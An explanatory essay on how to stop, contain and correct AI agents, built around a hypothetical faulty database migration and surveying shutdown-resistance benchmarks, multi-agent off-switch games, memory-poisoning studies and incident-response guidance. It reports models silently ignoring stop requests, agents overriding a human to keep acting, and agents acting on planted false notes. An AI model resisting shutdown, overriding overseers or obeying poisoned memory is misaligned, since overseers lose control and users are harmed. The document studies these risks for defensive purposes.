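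Overseers could easily miss a failure to stop. On the two benchmarks, most models that didn't comply never said so and issued the next command. A monitor that looked only for explicit refusals or delays would have missed 83 per cent of the failures on SWE-bench and 71 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

The SWE-chat results are probably the best guide to ordinary use, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each recording was to come from a test. The estimates averaged 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, 0.79 for SWE-chat, and 0.81 for recordings of real use from a separate collection.

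These tests examine how one model responds to a request, and none covers its subagents or background processes. The software blocked any command the model tried to run, and Biyani and colleagues note that a reply agreeing to stop doesn't establish a lasting shutdown. The migration agent could get a perfect score while its script kept copying wrong dates. An agent could also get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to send a stop request.

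### Training agents not to care when they stop

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train the neutrality that Thornley, one of the co-authors, had proposed. Their agents collected coins in small grid worlds, each with a button that delayed shutdown. An agent played the same world 32 times without remembering its earlier rounds. The reward for each coin was:

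reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *c* is the coin's value, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a round of the length it has chosen, and *a* is how many times it has already chosen that length. The current round is number *i*, there are *k* possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose a round can be long or short, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose long in the first two rounds. In the third, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.9 if it chooses long again and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

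In 200 unfamiliar worlds, agents trained this way mixed long and short rounds, while agents with an ordinary reward almost always chose the same length in a given world. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, about 74 per cent compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the agents with an ordinary reward.

Cullen and colleagues gave a small language model similar training and then offered it a chance to reduce oversight by influencing a human overseer. It took that chance on 47 per cent of 100 prompts, compared with 91 per cent for a model with ordinary training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had only two options, and one that had merely learned to answer at random would have scored about 50 per cent.

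The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* largely answers that doubt. It tests two larger models on 500 prompts in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for any given length of run. Training reduced the average probability of influencing shutdown from 62 to 30 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 42 to 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Random answers would have put both models near 50 per cent. However, Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score for every length of run. A neutral agent should influence shutdown in those cases.

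These experiments also test one model or agent at a time. The grid agents could only move around, and the language models answered multiple-choice questions, so neither had subagents or background processes to stop.

Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goals. It would answer the objection about consent if whatever corrupted those goals left neutrality intact. They expect neutrality to be easier to train reliably than good goals, because the rule is simple and a trainer can see how long a run lasted. But they acknowledge that it may be just as difficult, and they haven't yet compared the two.

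### When several agents must each agree

A low rate of refusal can still be a problem for a large group. Suppose an agent has 30 subagents, each of which fails to comply 3.6 per cent of the time, the average on Terminal-Bench. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 30 comply is

0.964³⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

Subagents that share a checkpoint and a task may tend to comply or refuse together, which would raise the chance that they all comply. But *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that working together can make agents less willing to comply.

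Each agent in their game has three choices. It can act immediately and override the off switch, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The human knows how good each outcome would be but sometimes chooses badly. If an agent is alone and its uncertainty follows a bell curve, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where μ is the value it expects from acting, σ² measures its uncertainty and β measures how erratic the human is. An uncertain agent has more to learn from the human's decision, so it is more willing to wait.

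In the example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other's to lose 0.48 if that one runs alone. Both σ and β are 1, so the limit is 0.5, and either agent would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, 40 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second. The table gives the first agent's expected results.

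| First agent's choice | Other agent is off | Other agent waits | Other agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

Waiting is best for an agent only if the other agent is off. If the other agent is on, the human might run only that agent's campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Acting ensures that its own campaign gets part of the budget. The second agent reasons the same way, so both override the human, even though neither cares about its own survival.

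The main result is that willingness to wait doesn't always carry over from single agents to groups. It does for any number of agents if the values of their actions simply add up, but Agrawal and colleagues show that small departures from additivity can be enough to prevent it. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from acting alone, but two actions together bring an extra 0.15. With the same σ and β, acting alongside the other agent is then worth 0.55 to it, which is above the limit, so it no longer waits.

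The value of the migration isn't just the sum of what each agent contributes. The copying agent might accept a stop when it is alone but refuse one if it expected the testing agent to keep running and approve a half-filled database. So overseers can't test each agent alone and infer that the group will stop. They could make each agent more willing to stop by halting the others from outside and telling it that they are off, because both agents in the example wait when the other is off. If the outside stop can reach every agent, none of them can override it.

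The game is too simple to predict how often real groups would refuse. The agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, and answer to one human. Agrawal and colleagues mostly analyse pairs of agents, and they say that communication or taking turns could make the problem better or worse.

### Is resistance the right problem?

Thorstad questions whether there is good reason to expect dangerous resistance to shutdown. He focuses on agents that would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) unless they shut down. The usual argument for expecting resistance is that staying on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. Without knowing an agent's goals and how it weighs them, we can't conclude that it would resist.

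Thorstad also objects to a theorem by Thornley, in which an agent compares the outcomes of staying on and shutting down. He says the theorem leaves out the shutdown request itself. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to stop gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be disastrous.

Thorstad finds the experiments unpersuasive too. The Palisade study involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model out of 13. He cites work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, in which three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers told them how to shut themselves down.

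Those he criticises can reply that he assumes the agent still cares what people want, when the fault may be that it doesn't. Thorstad anticipates this and asks for evidence that agents would care so little. *ShutdownMod*, published four months later, offers some evidence for each side. Some models refused even a clear request with a confirmed signature, but on SWE-chat they did so in less than 1 per cent of all tests, and none of the jobs threatened a catastrophe.

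Thorstad also argues that neutrality makes an agent give up too much. A neutral agent in a grid world chooses at random between a short round and a long one, even if the long round offers a hundred times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. They reply that in a less predictable world, a neutral agent would work as though it couldn't affect when it stops. It could still do its job well, though they haven't tested that. The loss would probably be small in the migration, because the company decides how long the agent runs. It would be larger for an agent that had to keep itself running, for instance by paying the rent on its server.

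Thorstad sets aside whether people can still stop a system after it has changed or created other systems. Even if he is right that agents will honour a request to stop, an agent could comply sincerely and still forget to stop a script it had started earlier.

### Counting what is left after an agent agrees

To settle how much a stop can rely on cooperation, researchers need to count the descendants that are still active after an agent has agreed to stop. They could combine *ShutdownMod* with a stand-down drill by letting the commands run inside a sealed network. Once an agent had started some scripts, scheduled jobs and subagents, they would take four steps:

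1. Send the agent a signed request to stop everything it started, and let it carry out its answer.
2. Ask for a list of everything it started.
3. Count what is still active from outside, and compare that with the agent's list and the registry.
4. Force a stop, then count again.

The count in step 3 would measure what an agent that agrees to stop leaves behind. If 300 agents agreed to stop and none left anything running, researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such agents would leave something running. They should also repeat the test with several agents working together.

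If comparing the lists showed that agents often named real processes that both the registry and an outside search had missed, overseers would have good reason to take the time to ask agents before cutting off model output.

Researchers should run the same test on models deliberately trained to resist shutdown, which Biyani and colleagues also want to test. Half of these agents would get the request first, and the other half would be stopped by force without warning. If the warned agents left more running, overseers who suspected an agent would do better to stop it by force first and make the request afterwards, with the agent's tools disconnected.

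## How much should a stop or correction cover?

In the database migration, some of what the agent leaves behind matters far more than the rest, and a simple count doesn't show the difference. A second copy of the script spoils another batch of records every minute. The address-checking service does useful work for the sales team, and the agent's notes have no effect until something reads them. The engineer has to decide which of these to stop, which to correct and which to leave alone.

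### A new model with the old notes

Suppose the engineers halt both scripts, blame the model for the swapped dates and install a better checkpoint on Tuesday evening. The new model still starts by reading the old notes, which use the swapped date layout. It also has the same tools, including the faulty script, so it may well start the copying again. At two o'clock the same nightly job sends it two records with different dates of birth, and it could approve the wrong one because it relies on the notes.

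Researchers have studied this problem mostly by planting false notes. The ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) completed between 91 and 97 per cent of their tasks when their memory was clean. With a planted note and no defences, they shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. A company that tested its new checkpoint with an empty memory would see only the high completion rates. Agents that stored whole passages were the most vulnerable, and those that summarised their notes or split them into separate facts were less so.

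*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces false notes from the session that stored them to a later one that could act on them. In one example, an agent reads a document with payment instructions valid until 30 June. It saves the instructions without the expiry date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on each of 24 set-ups, which combined two harnesses, four kinds of memory and three models. On average, the false content survived in memory in 84 per cent of cases, and in 50 per cent the agent later acted on it and caused the harm the case was testing for. The biggest drop came between retrieving the content, which agents did in 76 per cent of cases, and being guided by it, which happened in only 54 per cent. A replacement model therefore has some chance of rejecting a false note, though the study kept the same model throughout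 each case and didn't test a replacement directly. All three models still often acted on the false notes that had survived, at rates of 48 to 74 per cent depending on the set-up.

The same study tested repairs by giving the agent a general request that didn't identify the false entry. The agent removed or neutralised the false content 86 per cent of the time, but in about a third of those repairs it also lost notes it should have kept, so only 56 per cent of attempts succeeded on both counts. The harness made a large difference. With GPT-5.5 and a memory program called A-MEM, 93 per cent of repairs succeeded in OpenClaw but only 24 per cent in another harness, Hermes. A language model judged most of these results and agreed with human reviewers about 91 per cent of the time, which is good enough to trust a gap that wide.

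Even when an engineer knows which note is wrong, deleting it may not be enough, because agents write new notes based on old ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) therefore divides the later sessions that retrieve false content into those that retrieve only the original entry, those that retrieve only other entries with the same content, and those that retrieve both. Suppose ten sessions retrieve the swapped layout, four from Monday's note alone, three from later notes alone and three from both. Deleting Monday's note would fix only four of the ten.

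The company would do better to restore the agent's memory from a copy made before Monday's planning than to tell the model to be wary of its memory, since *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that protective prompts worked inconsistently across models. It could then add back any later notes that an engineer has checked.

The tools need correcting too. If the engineers fix the copying script but not the date routine in the company's code library, the agent's next script could swap the dates again. The billing team also has to install the corrected routine. A correction can reach further than a stop, because the billing program needs the new routine but may need to halt only during the installation.

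### Three conditions for a safe stop

These corrections take time, so the engineer will usually stop the faulty parts first, and stopping them can do harm. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out when a person can expect to be no worse off for using an agent that accepts shutdown. In their model, the agent acts, the person asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The system counts as shut down only if all subagents have stopped too.

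They score the outcome by its value to the person, with zero as a neutral level. For the migration, zero could be the company's position if it had never started the job. The three conditions are:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks whenever stopping has a higher expected value than continuing, given what the person can observe.
- **Caution:** the expected value of shutting down is at least zero.

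Together they guarantee that the expected value of using the agent is at least zero. The proof has three steps:

1. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a stop and an obedient system complies. The person gets the value of stopping.
2. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the person gets at least the value of stopping.
3. The overall expected value is therefore no lower than if the system always stopped, and caution ensures that this is at least zero.

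Caution prevents an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose the migration agent deleted each old record after copying it, and nobody else understood the new layout. Stopping the agent might then cost the company £50,000, while letting the faulty migration continue might cost £20,000. A vigilant engineer would let it continue, and the company would lose £20,000 even though the agent had disobeyed nobody.

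The guarantee applies to averages, so a particular job can still go badly. The engineer had no sign until Tuesday afternoon that the dates were wrong, and a vigilant person isn't required to act on a fault they can't see.

Whether a system is cautious can also depend on the system boundary. If a stop covers only the scripts and the nightly job, it may cost the company almost nothing. If it also covers the address-checking service, it interrupts sales, and the same agent might no longer meet the condition for being cautious.

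Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution are hard to check without knowing what the person really values. If designers could write that down, they could simply build an agent to pursue it. They suggest approximations that encourage small or reversible effects, including the penalty Turner and colleagues tested. Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. They point out that switching a system off directly may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, or ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents. Ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its user.

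Under utility indifference, an agent plans as though nobody will press the stop button, so it has no reason to prepare for a stop. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the agent plan for both a press and no press, while ignoring any effect it has on which one happens. In the earlier example, the helper without a stop function was worth 10 on the job and −1,000 after a press, while the stoppable one was worth 9.9 and 0. Adding the two cases gives −990 for the first helper and 9.9 for the second, so an agent with causal indifference builds the stoppable one.

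But the agent may build a helper that stops unsafely. The shutdown score in Carey and Everitt's result penalises only a failure to stop, so a copying script that stopped instantly and left customers locked would get a perfect score. The result also assumes that the agent's best plan is cautious.

### Halting, finishing the batch or rolling back

By the time the engineer gives the order at 3.10 p.m. on Tuesday, the script has been writing wrong dates for 24 hours and ten minutes. If it copies 100 customers a minute, it has spoiled about 145,000 records. The engineer can stop the script immediately, let it finish its batch, or roll back, which means undoing some or all of its work.

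| | Halt at once | Finish the batch | Roll back the batch | Roll back the migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers left locked | Up to 100 | None | None | None |
| Wrong records left | About 145,000 | Up to 100 more | About 145,000 | None |
| What has to keep running | Nothing | Script, for up to a minute | Undo program, briefly | Undo program, perhaps for hours |

Finishing the batch is probably the best choice here, because it increases the number of records to repair by less than 0.1 per cent and leaves no account locked. If the script were sending customers' details to a stranger, the engineer should halt it at once, because unlocking 100 accounts later is easier than getting the details back.

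Rolling back the whole migration would remove the wrong dates, but also any changes staff have made in the new database since Monday. It couldn't retrieve anything that has already left the company, such as records the testing agent has copied.

A rollback also needs a program with access to the databases. The engineers shouldn't leave the agent to write it, because the agent could make the same mistake about the layout again. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends preparing rollback plans in advance and mapping what depends on the agent.

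Better design can make an immediate halt safe. If the script had used the databases' own locks and run each batch as a single transaction, the databases would have discarded an unfinished batch and released its locks when the connection closed.

### Withdrawing two models from everyone

Overseers sometimes stop more than they need to because they have no way to stop less. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Three days after the public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign staff. The company could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone.

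So Americans lost a service the order didn't forbid them to use, and the defenders lost a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers could. According to Perez, access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether even the narrower suspension was necessary. The government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

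Anthropic's eventual remedy was narrower still. It trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated method. The classifier wasn't ready until the end of June, but the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. A precise stop often has to be built before anyone needs it. To carry out this order precisely, Anthropic would have had to collect its users' nationalities in advance, which would have had its own drawbacks.

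Uncertainty about how far a problem has spread can make a stop too wide or too narrow. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that this uncertainty could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many tools and services.

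### Keeping evidence and restarting

Engineers can narrow a stop once they know what went wrong, but the stop may destroy the evidence they need. Killing the migration agent would erase its working text, perhaps including its reason for starting the second copy of the script.

Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organisations to keep the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints, environment, logs and the actions that controls rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. They also advise that logs be timestamped and tamper-resistant, that people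 verify the important facts, and that any model that helps come from a different family than the one under investigation.

Under the practices, organisations should also automatically shut down the affected runs but only pause similar agents while they investigate whether those agents were involved. A pause keeps more evidence than a shutdown and is easier to reverse. In the migration, the engineer could let the script finish its batch, pause the agent's control group, copy what is in memory and then kill the group.

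Some advice on retiring agents seems to conflict with this. In the same IT Brew article, Bourgault recommends deactivating an agent but archiving its prompts and knowledge in case the company needs the agent again. Will Pocknell of Insight, another technology company, describes removing everything associated with the agent, almost as if it had never existed. The company can do both by moving a sealed copy of the notes and scripts to storage that no agent can read, then deleting the originals from its working systems.

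The agencies' conditions for restarting, as National Law Review summarises them, include:

1. Rebuild the model, harness, container images and tool settings from versions that somebody has verified.
2. Fix or report any weakness that the agent exploited.
3. Check that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown controls work.
4. Confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
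5. Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

If the incident happened during training, the recovery also mustn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later.

A company restarting the migration should add the agent's memory to the first item, or the rebuilt agent would read the old notes. The fourth item is harder than it looks because many dates are still valid after the day and month are swapped. 25 December gets an impossible month, but 4 March becomes 3 April. Of the 365 dates in an ordinary year, 132 change into another valid date, so a check for impossible dates would miss more than a third of the errors. The engineers should replay some of Monday's batches and compare every date with the old database. They should also repair the spoiled records by copying the dates again, because swapping them all back would spoil any that staff had already corrected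 by hand.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote these practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An honest mistake about a date format probably doesn't qualify. Harm that an attacker causes by planting instructions doesn't qualify either, because the definition treats the agent's resulting actions as instructed. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises that exclusion. He also objects that the monitoring advice omits the accounts and tokens through which agents act, and that the document isn't addressed to the outside organisations that agents have broken into.

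Even so, the agencies cover restarting in more detail than most laws do. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found no full explanation in any of them of what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume. He cites the return of the Claude models as an example of a restart that proceeded in stages and depended on evidence.

### Weighing each part

To decide whether a stop should include a particular part, overseers can compare the harm from leaving it running with the harm from stopping it. They should stop it if

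p × h × t > c + k × t

where *p* is the chance that the part is doing harm, *h* is the harm it does per hour if so, and *t* is the number of hours until people can find out. Stopping it causes one-off damage *c* and costs *k* for each hour without it.

Suppose the engineers need four hours to investigate the migration. With invented but plausible figures, and no one-off damage because the script finishes its batch first, the comparison looks like this:

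| | Chance of harm | Harm per hour | Harm if left running | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying script | 100% | £500 | £2,000 | £200 |
| Testing agent | 20% | £100 | £80 | £40 |
| Address-checking service | 2% | £1,000 | £80 | £1,600 |

The engineers should stop the script, lock out the testing agent and leave the address service running. Stopping the service would make sense only if the chance that it was doing harm exceeded 40 per cent. They could probably find out within minutes whether it was doing harm by checking whether it uses the faulty date routine.

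The cause of the problem can change every row. A swapped date gives little reason to doubt the agent's other work. But if the engineers found that an attacker had been controlling the agent for months, the chance that the address service was harmful might rise from 2 to 50 per cent. Leaving it on would then cost an expected £2,000, more than stopping it. Overseers who don't know the cause may therefore need to begin with a wide stop and restore each part as they clear it.

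In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that people can need weeks to understand why an AI system failed. It recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system while people investigate. Over several weeks, the one-off damage from stopping a part matters less, and the decision depends mostly on whether p × h is greater than k.

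Overseers can sometimes avoid the choice by splitting a part and stopping only the piece that creates the risk. The nightly job's comparison of the two databases is useful because it shows which records need repair. The risk comes from sending the mismatched pairs to a model that relies on the wrong notes. The engineer can keep the comparison and have the job write the mismatches to a file for a person to read instead.

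Other parts should be stopped or left running together. If a watchdog would restart the copying script, the script will keep running unless the engineers stop both. They should compare the harm from leaving both on with the harm from stopping both.

These figures are hard to estimate well during an emergency. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost. The company could measure part of this directly by switching off the address service for an hour on a quiet morning. That would give it a rough value for *k*, although the cost could be higher on a busy afternoon.
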